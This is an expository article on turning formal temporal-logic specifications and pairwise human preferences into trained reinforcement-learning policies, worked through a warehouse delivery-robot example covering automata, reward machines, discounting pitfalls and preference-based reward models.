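# Combining formal task specifications with reinforcement learning from preferences

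## Two ways to tell a learning agent what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act by trying things out in an environment and receiving feedback on the results. Traditionally, the feedback is a number called the reward, produced by a function that a person has to write. Good reward functions have proved hard to write, and researchers have developed two other ways to state a task. One is a formal specification, a formula or automaton that determines whether any recorded run of the agent counts as doing the task. The other is a collection of comparisons, in each of which a judge picks the better of two runs. Either kind of statement must then be turned into a trained policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes, and parts of the task can be lost in the process.

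### States, actions and returns

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent knows the states and actions but not the probabilities, so it has to learn about them by acting.

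A delivery robot, for example, might work on a warehouse floor divided into square cells. The state is the cell the robot is in, and the actions are moves in the four directions. A move east might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was because its wheels slipped. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one run.

A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The learning algorithm scores a whole trajectory by its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 6.56 to the return at time step 4 and 3.49 at step 10. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the environment's randomness.

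### Why it is hard to write the reward by hand

Suppose the robot must collect a package and then reach the loading dock, without ever entering a wet cell. The episode ends on delivery. A natural first reward function gives 10 points for the delivery and subtracts 1 for each entry into a wet cell.

Suppose the robot never slips, and the shortest route crosses one wet cell at step 2 and delivers at step 4, while the dry route delivers at step 10. The wet route then returns 6.56 − 0.81 = 5.75 and the dry route 3.49, so a perfectly trained robot drives through the water. The dry route returns more only if the penalty exceeds about 3.8. The penalty needed to enforce "never" also depends on the floor plan. In a building where the dry route takes until step 20, it has to exceed about 6.6.

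A huge penalty is not a reliable solution either. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that loses points whenever it enters a heavy-machinery site. If it enters a few of these sites by accident early in training, it can learn to stay still.

Practitioners mostly deal with this by tinkering with the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with the researchers behind eight publications about how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written down a linear reward function and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them.

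Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts at work and found a more specific mistake. The experts judged how good each action looked in each state on its own, whereas the algorithm optimises the accumulated reward. For example, a designer might encourage the delivery robot by giving it two points for each step it stands next to the dock. At γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 20 points, twice the value of a delivery, and a delivery would end the episode. This is reward hacking, which Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe as maximising the cumulative reward without carrying out the intended task.

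People seem to need help even when choosing among ready-made reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for that choice. In a test of the metric, 11 self-identified practitioners had to pick reward functions that matched another person's preferences.

Jothimurugan and colleagues trace the trouble to the fact that a reward function has to both define what the agent should accomplish and guide the agent towards learning it. One could drop the guidance and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which according to Shah is what practitioners typically do. This reward is faithful to the task but nearly useless early in training, since a robot that has completed 99 per cent of the task receives the same 0 as one that has done nothing.

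The delivery robot faces a further obstacle. It should be rewarded for entering the dock only if the package is on board, but the state records only the robot's cell, which is the same with or without the package. No function r(s, a) can therefore reward the two visits differently. The task needs a non-Markovian reward, one that depends on the history and not only on the current state and action. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a robot that must go to a target and come back has to head in opposite directions from the same spot, depending on which leg it is on. An engineer can fix a small case by adding "carrying the package" to the state, while a formal specification provides a systematic way to track the relevant history.

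### The task as a formula

Writing a specification starts with choosing a few propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state. This example needs three: p, the robot is in the package's cell (where it picks the package up); d, the robot is at the dock; and h, the robot is on wet floor. The package and the dock are in different cells, and neither cell is wet. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it, so the package cell gets the label {p}, the dock {d}, each wet cell {h}, and every other cell the empty set ∅. This turns a trajectory into a sequence of labels. The specification applies only to that sequence, so anything the labels omit, such as speed, noise or a bystander's nervousness, doesn't affect whether the trajectory satisfies it.

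Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about the order of events in such a sequence. It adds a few temporal operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds now or at some later step and that φ holds at every step before it. F φ, "eventually φ", is shorthand for "true until φ", and G φ, "always φ", is shorthand for "not eventually not φ". The delivery task becomes

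F(p ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬h

or in words: at some point the robot is at the package and from that point on it eventually reaches the dock, and at no point is it on wet floor. "Eventually" includes the present moment, so a cell that held both the package and the dock would satisfy the first half at a stroke. Putting them in different cells rules that out.

Tasks like this are common in the literature. In Shah's dissertation, a robot must package an item and take it to the loading dock without hitting a wall. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a robot must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on the decorations.

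LTL was originally defined over infinite sequences, which suit an operating system or a patrol that never finishes. A delivery does finish, and the version for finite sequences is LTLf. It has the same grammar, but some formulas change meaning. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) points out that G F d, "always eventually d", is one of them. On an infinite run, it means that the robot visits the dock infinitely often. On a finite run, it means only that the robot is at the dock at the last step, because every step, including the last, needs a dock visit at or after it. The delivery formula doesn't nest "always" and "eventually" this way, so it means the same thing in both versions.

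### The task as an automaton

A program can do little with a formula before converting it into an executable form. This conversion is always possible for LTLf. *DeepDFA* (2026) states that any LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. The automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.

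The automaton for the delivery task has four states:

- Nothing done, where it starts. The label {p} moves it to "package held" and {h} moves it to "violated". Any other label, {d} included, leaves it where it is.
- Package held. The label {d} moves it to "delivered", {h} moves it to "violated", and anything else leaves it in place.
- Delivered, the only accepting state. The formula would still forbid wet floor after this point, but the episode stops here, so no further label arrives.
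- Violated. No label leads out of it.

A robot that passes the dock before finding the package might produce the label sequence {d}, ∅, {p}, ∅, {d}. The first two labels leave the automaton in "nothing done". The third takes it to "package held", the fourth changes nothing, and the fifth takes it to "delivered", so it accepts. Only the second dock visit counts, because the automaton's state records whether the robot has already picked up the package, which the robot's cell does not show.

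A robot that grabs the package and cuts across the water produces the sequence {p}, {h}, {d}. The automaton goes to "package held", then to "violated", and stays there when the robot reaches the dock. It rejects the sequence, and no bonus for speed can offset the violation.

The automaton's memory can also be used for training. Running the automaton alongside the environment, as a product process, makes the reward Markovian again, and a reward machine goes further by attaching rewards to the automaton's transitions. Neither method by itself solves the problem that the feedback is a single yes or no for a whole trajectory, which gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) identifies this coarse feedback and the dependence on history as the two fundamental difficulties of learning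 from specifications.

### From a verdict to a score

When the quantities of interest are continuous, a specification can yield a number instead of true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals and puts time bounds on its operators, so it can express "within 20 seconds" or "at least half a metre away". Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, argued that a yes-or-no answer suits such signals badly because it treats a tiny excess over a limit the same as a large one. They used robustness instead, a number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and whose size measures the margin.

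The inequality f(x) ≥ μ has the score f(x) − μ, and f(x) ≤ μ has the score μ − f(x). "Not" flips the sign of a score. "And" takes the minimum of two scores, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" applies "and" across every time in its window, so it takes the minimum over the window. "Eventually" applies "or" in the same way, so it takes the maximum.

Apply this to the last leg of the delivery, with the package already on board. For 20 seconds the robot must keep at least 0.5 metres from the wet patch, and within those 20 seconds it must come within 0.3 metres of the dock. Suppose the sensors take three readings:

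| Time | Distance to wet patch | Score (distance − 0.5) | Distance to dock | Score (0.3 − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 1.5 | 4.0 m | −3.7 |
| 10 s | 0.8 m | 0.3 | 2.0 m | −1.7 |
| 20 s | 1.5 m | 1.0 | 0.1 m | 0.2 |

The "always" part scores the minimum of its column, 0.3. The "eventually" part scores the maximum of its column, 0.2. The "and" between them takes the smaller score, so the robustness is 0.2 and the robot has satisfied the formula. By a theorem that Donzé and Maler restate from earlier work, the verdict would stay the same if the distances were off by less than 0.2 metres. The robustness would also be 0.2 if the robot had reached the dock at second 10 with the same clearance from the water, since this measure doesn't reflect how close the robot came to missing the deadline. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness to measure that.

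It helps a learning agent to receive a score before the episode ends, when part of the signal does not exist yet. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that is sure to contain the final robustness. In the example, distances cannot be negative, so after the reading at 10 seconds the final robustness must lie between −1.7 and 0.3.

### The task as comparisons

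The second way is to have a person compare examples of behaviour, which requires no propositions or formula. For example, a person watches two trajectories of the delivery robot. In the first, the robot collects the package, takes the dry route and delivers at step 10. In the second, it crosses the water and delivers at step 4. The person judges the first better, written τ₁ ≻ τ₂. In the framework that Abdelkareem and colleagues review, such judgements replace the numeric reward in the MDP. The person can also compare single states or actions, but whole trajectories are the most common choice because people find it easiest to assess a run together with its outcome.

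The judgement comes without a reason, so it fits "stay off wet floor" and "prefer long routes" equally well. A third trajectory would help to separate these, such as a dry route that also delivers but takes 30 steps. The person would presumably rank it below the 10-step delivery. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a general version of this difficulty, in which the preference concerns the whole trajectory and the learner has to work out which states and actions earned it. The common method is to fit a reward model to many such judgements, often under the Bradley–Terry model, and then train a policy on the fitted reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in reward.

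Comparisons, however, can capture things that the formula misses. For example, two deliveries might both arrive dry at step 10, but one sweeps past a warehouse worker at elbow height. The automaton accepts both. Most people would immediately prefer the other delivery, even if they had never thought to define a proposition for startling workers.

### What each side offers, and three ways to join them

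A specification defines exactly which trajectories satisfy the task, tracks the order of events through the automaton's state, and lets a program check any recorded run without asking anyone. But somebody has to be able to write it, and it does not show which of two successful runs is better. Comparisons draw on preferences that people have not put into words, and Abdelkareem and colleagues stress that they open reinforcement learning to users who are not experts in reward design. However, a finite set of comparisons does not guarantee that the robot will never enter the water.

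Formal specifications and preferences have different enough strengths that combining them looks worthwhile, and researchers have tried it in three ways. One is to use an automaton or a model checker (a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula) to compare runs instead of a human judge. It could rank a run that ended with the agent holding the package above one in which the agent never found it, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict would reject both.

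It is also possible to go the other way and learn an automaton that nobody has written down from comparisons. Shah lets a user label single examples as acceptable or not and also say which of two examples is better, and finds that combining labels with comparisons can reduce the number of labels needed to learn the specification.

A person can also write the formula and keep it fixed, so that the comparisons settle only what it leaves open, as in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025). For the delivery robot, the wet floor would stay forbidden whatever the judge prefers, while the judge's answers would decide how much distance the robot keeps from the staff.

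## From a temporal formula to a trained policy

The usual method converts the formula into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the environment, attaches rewards to the automaton's transitions, and trains a policy on the result with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The first two steps preserve the task exactly. The rewards may not, because the algorithm maximises their discounted sum, whereas the formula only specifies which runs satisfy it.

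### The product process

The product process combines the delivery automaton with the warehouse. Its state is a pair (s, u), where s is the robot's cell and u is one of the automaton's four states. When the robot takes action a and lands in cell s′, the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves to u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), where δ is its transition function and L is the labelling function. The pair (s′, u′) follows (s, u) with probability P(s′ | s, a), the same as in the warehouse alone. A floor of 100 cells gives 400 pairs, but the robot chooses actions in only 200 of them, because the episode ends when the automaton reaches "delivered" or "violated".

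The reward is 1 for the transition from "package held" to "delivered" and 0 for all others. In the product process, this reward depends only on the current pair and the next move. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product process as in the original environment where the automaton assigns the rewards.

Any standard algorithm can take over from here. Tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest, stores a number Q(s, u, a) for each pair and action, which estimates the discounted return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards

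r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The first successful delivery raises the estimate for the final move into the dock. Later runs raise the estimate for the move before it, and so on back to the start. If the robot keeps trying every action in every pair, the estimates converge and the best action in each pair gives an optimal policy. With too many states for a table, a neural network approximates Q, at the price of the convergence guarantee.

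### Reward machines and counterfactual experience

A reward machine generalises this arrangement. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of terminal states, a function that gives the next state from the current state and the propositions that are true, and a function that outputs rewards. In a simple reward machine, each transition outputs a number. In the general version, each machine state outputs a reward function r(s, a, s′), which can, for example, penalise using too much motor force. As Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) note in *Do It for HER*, the automaton of an LTLf formula is a simple reward machine whose rewards are 0 and 1. A designer can also write the machine directly or learn it from data, including comparisons.

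The learning program has the machine's rules, so the robot can learn more from each move. Suppose it wanders into the dock without the package. With plain Q-learning, it learns only that entering the dock with nothing done earns 0. But the program can also use the rules to work out that the same move would have earned 1 from the machine state "package held". Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real move from s to s′, the program computes the reward and next machine state that would have followed from each non-terminal machine state, and gives all these experiences to the learner. The robot may therefore already know the way to the dock when it first finds the package.

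CRM with tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, because the probability of moving from s to s′ does not depend on the machine's state. In the delivery task, this holds if the package is too light to affect how the wheels move. If a heavy package made the wheels slip more, the environment's state would have to include the load, and driving without the package would no longer provide usable experience for driving with it.

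The gains from CRM can be large. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 points per lap. With CRM, it averaged about nine laps per episode by the end of training. Without CRM, the same base algorithm still did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps, which took over three days of computation. CRM needs more computation per step because it makes one update for every machine state.

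CRM works best when the robot often reaches one goal while pursuing another. On a second task, a one-way run through a series of checkpoints with the large reward only at the last, CRM succeeded in only some runs. Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) did best on this task. It trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses between them. But each transition policy learns to finish its own stage as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next. On the lap task, the HRM robot ran at full speed to each turning point, overshot, and completed only about six laps, whereas the CRM robot learned to brake in advance.

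Jothimurugan and colleagues' DiRL algorithm takes later stages into account. In their example, a robot must visit either of two corners and then a target, but one corner has no direct path to the target. DiRL turns the specification into a graph whose edges are subtasks, trains a policy for each edge, estimates how often each policy succeeds, and picks the path with the highest product of success probabilities. It therefore rejects an easily reached corner if the robot can't get from there to the target. DiRL does not guarantee an optimal policy, but it learned robotic pick-and-place tasks with fewer than 400,000 samples.

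### Remedies for sparse reward

CRM and the hierarchical methods both help with sparse reward, but they still need the robot to reach some goal occasionally. Reward shaping adds feedback between those successes. For example, a designer might give the robot a reward equal to its negative distance to the dock at each step, although this can change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping avoids that risk. It assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over a whole run, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If every terminal state has potential 0, every run from the same start gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

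Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone, as if the robot could trigger any transition at will. For the delivery machine at γ = 0.9, "package held" is one transition away from a reward of 1, so its value is 1, and "nothing done" has value 0.9. The potentials are the negatives of these values. The robot receives an extra 0.09 for each step with nothing done and 0.1 for each step with the package, which slightly encourages it to fetch the package. It also receives 0.9 or 1.0 for driving into the water, because "violated" must have the same potential as "delivered". The additions total 0.9 for every run, so driving into the water gives no lasting advantage, but a robot that has just started exploring has not learned this yet. In the experiments, shaping sped up Q-learning and CRM in gridworlds but did not help in continuous environments.

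Hindsight experience replay (HER) uses failed runs instead. If the robot ends up somewhere other than the dock, HER stores a second copy of the run with that point as the goal, so the copy counts as a success. This requires a goal with coordinates that a program can replace, and the bare proposition d has none. Olivieri and colleagues therefore use a logic whose propositions are themselves formulas, such as (x − x_g)² + (y − y_g)² < r² for "within r of the goal". They combined HER with CRM on continuous-control tasks, and the results suggest that the combination improves on CRM alone when the goals are complex.

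Another approach changes the learner's value estimates. In *HDCS*, Xu and Fekri (2025) first discover which subgoals are prerequisites for others, then shape the critic, which estimates returns. They report that critic shaping solves tasks two to three times as fast without changing the optimal policies.

### How discounting changes the task

All these methods try to reach the optimal policy for the reward sooner. That policy may not be the best one for the formula.

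Suppose the robot has the package and two ways to finish. Policy A drives along the edge of the wet patch and reaches the dock in 2 steps with probability 0.7, and otherwise slides into the water. Policy B takes a detour and always arrives in 8 steps. B is clearly better at satisfying the formula. With a reward of 1 on acceptance and γ = 0.9, however, the expected returns are

A: 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.567

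B: 0.9⁸ = 0.430

so perfect training produces a robot that ends up in the water in 30 per cent of its runs.

B scores higher only if γ⁸ > 0.7γ², that is, if γ exceeds 0.7^(1/6), or about 0.942. At γ = 0.99 the detour scores 0.923 and the direct route 0.686. If the detour took 50 steps, the threshold would rise to about 0.993. If it took 8 steps and the direct route failed only once in a hundred runs, the threshold would be about 0.998. The designer cannot calculate the threshold in advance because it depends on the success probabilities and route lengths, which the robot has to learn. Choosing a γ very close to 1 makes the problem rarer, but it also tends to slow learning because the estimates depend on events much further in the future.

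No value of γ below 1 is high enough for every environment. Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan proved a general result of this kind in 2021, and Jothimurugan and colleagues explain it with a small example that carries over to the robot. The robot can take a gamble that puts it at the dock or in the water with equal probability, or it can go to an automatic door that opens with probability ε at each step and leads straight to the dock. Waiting at the door eventually succeeds with probability 1. But its discounted value is εγ²/(1 − γ + γε), against γ/2 for the gamble, so waiting has the higher value only if ε > (1 − γ)/γ. For any γ below 1, this fails when ε is small enough. At γ = 0.99, the door has to open more often than once in 99 steps.

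More generally, the theorem states that for some infinite-horizon specifications, no discounted reward function chosen without knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that its optimal policy is also optimal for the specification. This is true even if the reward depends on the whole history, so a reward machine doesn't solve the problem.

It does not apply to specifications with a fixed horizon H, where only the first H steps matter. The designer can give a reward of 1 after step H if the run satisfied the specification and 0 otherwise. Every success is then rewarded at the same time, so discounting scales every policy's expected return equally and B beats A. However, a fixed horizon changes the task from "eventually deliver" to "deliver within H steps". With H = 10 and a door that opens once in a hundred steps, the robot gets nine chances and succeeds with probability about 0.09,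 so the gamble is the better policy for the new task.

### Tasks without an end

Some tasks are meant never to end. A patrol robot, for example, might have to keep returning to the dock forever, which LTL over infinite runs expresses as G F d. A DFA cannot check this requirement because it accepts or rejects finite sequences, and any finite patrol could be followed by endless further visits to the dock or by none.

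The pipeline therefore needs an automaton over infinite words, meaning infinite sequences of labels. The standard example is a Büchi automaton, which looks like a finite automaton but accepts a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. The patrol needs only two states, an accepting state that the automaton enters whenever the robot is at the dock and another that it enters otherwise. A formula such as F G d, "eventually stay at the dock forever", is harder because a Büchi automaton has to guess when the permanent stay begins. A common solution is to make the guess an extra action, so that the agent learns when to make it.

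A reward for each accepting visit raises the discounting problem again, since ordinary discounting favours early and frequent visits. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) adopts a scheme from earlier work in which the discount factor depends on the state. The agent receives a small reward r in each accepting state and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² in the others, so time between visits reduces the return very little.

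A robot that starts at the dock and returns every ten steps forever has a return of 0.56 with r = 0.1, 0.92 with r = 0.01 and 0.99 with r = 0.001. A robot that visits three times and then stops has a return of at most 3r, which shrinks towards 0. As r becomes smaller, the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula. But it is hard to know how small r must be. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that the right discount factor for such reductions depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same unknown as before.

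### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Even with an ideal objective, the robot has to learn about its environment from samples. An algorithm has a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee if, after a number of samples that can be calculated in advance, it very probably returns a policy close to the best one. That number can depend on how many states and actions there are, how close to the best the policy must be and how confident the user wants to be, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

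They don't exist for "eventually reach the dock". Suppose the robot can either wait at door 1 or enter a one-way corridor that ends at door 2. In one building, door 1 never opens and door 2 opens with probability x at each step. In another building, the doors are swapped. In each building, the right choice succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0.

If the algorithm's budget allows 10,000 attempts at the doors and x is one in a million, the probability that it sees any door open is about 1 per cent. If no door opens, the two buildings look identical, so it returns the same policy for both and fails completely in one of them. A bigger budget doesn't solve the problem, because for any budget, x can be so small that the algorithm will probably never see a door open.

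Yang, Littman and Carbin published this impossibility result in 2021, as did Alur and his co-authors. Jothimurugan and colleagues stress that it holds however fast the budget grows with the size of the problem. Yang, Littman and Carbin also showed that the only exceptions are finitary specifications, for which some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether the specification is satisfied. "Deliver within 50 steps and stay dry until then" is finitary, but "eventually deliver" is not, nor is "never enter the water" if the robot runs forever.

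The result concerns the worst case, so a robot in an ordinary warehouse may still learn quickly. But it explains why discounted rewards are so much easier to handle. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.00003 of its full value, so the algorithm can safely ignore a door that opens once in a million steps. Discounting also made the robot prefer the wet route, because it gave little weight to the distant future.

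### What the replies cost

Voloshin, Verma and Yue proposed eventual discounting in 2023. It applies the discount only when the run visits an accepting state, so time between visits does not reduce the value. With a single reward of 1 for delivery, policy A is worth 0.7 and policy B is worth 1, whatever γ is. Jothimurugan and colleagues say the method preserves optimal behaviour. However, a delivery after 8 steps has the same value as one after 8,000, so faster delivery earns the robot no extra reward. The method also cannot provide a PAC guarantee for unrestricted LTL, because the impossibility result covers every algorithm.

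The logic itself can also include the preference for speed. In discounted LTL, which Alur and others studied in 2023, near-term events count for more than distant ones, and the specification translates directly into discounted rewards. This removes the mismatch by changing the objective. A policy that scores higher in discounted LTL is better by definition, and discounted LTL is the wrong language for a user who cares only about reliability.

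Finitary specifications allow PAC guarantees and a faithful reward, but somebody must set a deadline. If it is too short, the task may become impossible or favour gambles, as in the slow-door example. A longer deadline reduces these risks but delays the reward, which makes learning harder.

The remaining option is to assume something about the environment. PAC algorithms exist if the user can supply a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. For example, if every possible event has a probability of at least 0.01 per step, a door that has stayed shut for 459 attempts very probably never opens, since a working door would stay shut that long less than 1 per cent of the time. It is also sufficient to know which transitions are possible, how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour, or probabilistic bounds on how long runs last. These assumptions are plausible in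 a simulator that the user has built, but for a real warehouse they are guesses, and the guarantee may not hold if they are wrong.

### Robustness as a reward

STL robustness may help with sparse reward because it gives failed runs different scores. A delivery attempt that stops 1 metre from the dock scores higher than one that stops 4 metres away. But robustness also depends on history. The "always keep 0.5 metres from the wet patch" part takes a minimum over the run, so the final score may depend on a near miss that the robot's current position doesn't show. For this formula, the agent only needs to store the smallest distance so far. Nested operators with time limits need much more memory. A common solution is to give the agent a window of past observations, but this window becomes very large for long tasks.

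Maximising expected robustness can also favour a policy that satisfies the formula by a wide margin in a few runs and violates it in many others, as Bozkurt and colleagues point out. Suppose one route keeps the robot 2.5 metres from the wet patch in half of its runs, for a robustness of 2.0, but only 0.3 metres away in the other half, for a robustness of −0.2. Its expected robustness is 0.9. A second route always keeps the robot 1 metre away and scores 0.5, so maximising expected robustness selects the first route even though it breaks the rule in half of its runs.

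Units cause a similar problem. If a formula joins a distance in metres and a load in kilograms with "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two numbers, so switching from metres to centimetres can change which requirement the agent works on. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, avoid this by giving every proposition a value between 0 and 1. In their version of cart-pole, where a cart must balance a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the angle reaches 0.209 radians. The operators combine these values as they combine robustness scores, except that "not" subtracts the value from 1 instead of flipping its sign.

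They construct a quantitative reward monitor from a formula of this kind. The monitor is a finite machine with registers that store running minimums and maximums, and at each step it outputs the formula's current value as a reward. If the agent violates a safety formula, the reward stays at zero or below for the rest of the run. The agent needs to observe the registers because they hold all the information about past events. However, the formal definition of the product pairs the environment's state only with the monitor's state. Unless the monitor's state includes the registers, the reward still depends on history.

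Adalat and Belardinelli compared three rewards in twelve environments: each environment's own hand-written reward, a Boolean monitor that rewards only satisfaction of the formula, and their quantitative monitor. They measured task completion with a separate score hidden from the agent and averaged it over training, so faster learning raised the score.

| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Quantitative |
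|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Taxi | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in all of the twelve environments except Frozen Lake. In most gridworlds the difference was small, which Adalat and Belardinelli attribute to distance measures that ignore obstacles. For example, a robot rewarded for being near the dock may press against the wall beside it. The hand-written reward was best in nine environments, so the monitors mostly provided part of the benefit of a good manual reward, though in Acrobot they provided nearly all of it.

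A designer can also use STL formulas to trigger the transitions of a reward machine. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* did this in a grid where an agent must pick up a key and open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents with the machine reached a mean reward of 0.979, against 0.197 for the same training algorithm without it. Each method had five training runs, and the mean without the machine, with its standard deviation of 0.440, matches what one success and four complete failures would produce. The formulas expressed little more than "eventually has the key", so the result is better evidence for reward machines than for STL.

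The same work uses STL in a more interesting way in cart-pole. The cart had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right, with rewards of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 per step and never went to B. The researchers added a formula that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps, starting at any point between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of around 3,000, whereas some earlier runs had stayed at around 800. Someone first had to notice how the agents were getting stuck before this formula could be added.

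For timed requirements, Bozkurt and colleagues build the machine directly from the STL formula. If the rule is that the robot must leave the staff area within 30 seconds of entering, each entry starts a new deadline, and a plain finite automaton cannot measure elapsed time. They therefore use a timed automaton that starts a new copy of itself, with its own clock, for each deadline and accepts only if every copy accepts. The agent observes a list of the copies and their clocks. The list has a size limit, 50 entries in the experiments, and when it is full the machine discards new entries along with their share of the reward. The machine also treats a condition near its boundary as true with some probability, so a larger safety margin yields more reward.

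They tested this on five simulated systems: cart-pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. Each had to reach a region on one side, then one on the other, without leaving a safe zone. A harder version also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of every visit to either region. The competing agents were rewarded with STL robustness and had either a window of 5, 50 or 500 past observations or a neural network with memory. On the easier version, they did about as well as the agents with the reward machine on only one of the robot arms. On the harder version, the competing agents' performance fell sharply, while the agents with the reward machine satisfied the formula in all or nearly all test runs.

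A variant of the machine with plain true-or-false conditions satisfied the formulas about as often as the full version, but usually with smaller margins. In these tests, then, the agents completed the task mainly because of the machine's memory, while the graded conditions mainly made them keep a safer distance. The experiments provide less evidence about discounting, because the method's theory relies on separate discount factors for accepting and other states, but the experiments used 0.99 for both. An early success was therefore still worth more than a late one.

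## From pairwise comparisons to a trained policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning needs no formula or hand-written reward machine. It trains the policy on a reward model fitted to a judge's comparisons.

### The training loop

Researchers have trained agents from comparisons since at least 2011, at first on small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to neural networks. For the delivery robot, their loop would run as follows:

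1. The robot drives around under its current policy, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts short segments out of the recorded runs and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
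3. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

The three steps run in parallel, so the person keeps judging the robot's behavior as it changes during training. In the experiments, each segment lasted one to two seconds, and the person took three to five seconds to answer. The program fitted several reward models to different random samples of the answers, then showed the person the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

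Christiano and colleagues also had to remove episode endings that revealed information about the task. Many simulators end the episode when a robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this alone that falling matters. Ending an episode on delivery would reveal the task in the same way, so here the robot keeps driving after it reaches the dock.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model r̂(s, a) assigns a number to each step, and the predicted reward R of a segment is the sum over its steps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

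P = σ(R₁ − R₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where σ is the logistic function. If the person prefers segment 1, the comparison adds −ln P to the loss. If the person prefers segment 2, it adds −ln(1 − P), and a tie adds the average of the two. The program adjusts r̂ to make the total loss as small as possible.

Suppose the current reward model gives a summed reward of 2.0 to a segment in which the robot carries the package around the wet patch, and 0.5 to one in which it drives through. The predicted probability that the person prefers the dry segment is σ(1.5), or 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the person prefers the dry segment and 1.70 if they prefer the wet one, so a surprising answer influences the next fit much more than an expected one.

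Some surprising answers are slips, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. This changes the prediction from 0.82 to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05 = 0.79. No prediction can then fall below 0.05, so a single slip adds at most about 3.0 to the loss.

### How many comparisons it takes

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons for each. The agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although each result with human judges came from a single run. They also trained agents on seven Atari games, using 5,500 comparisons for each. The agents improved substantially on most of the games, but the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert. Finally, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900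 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

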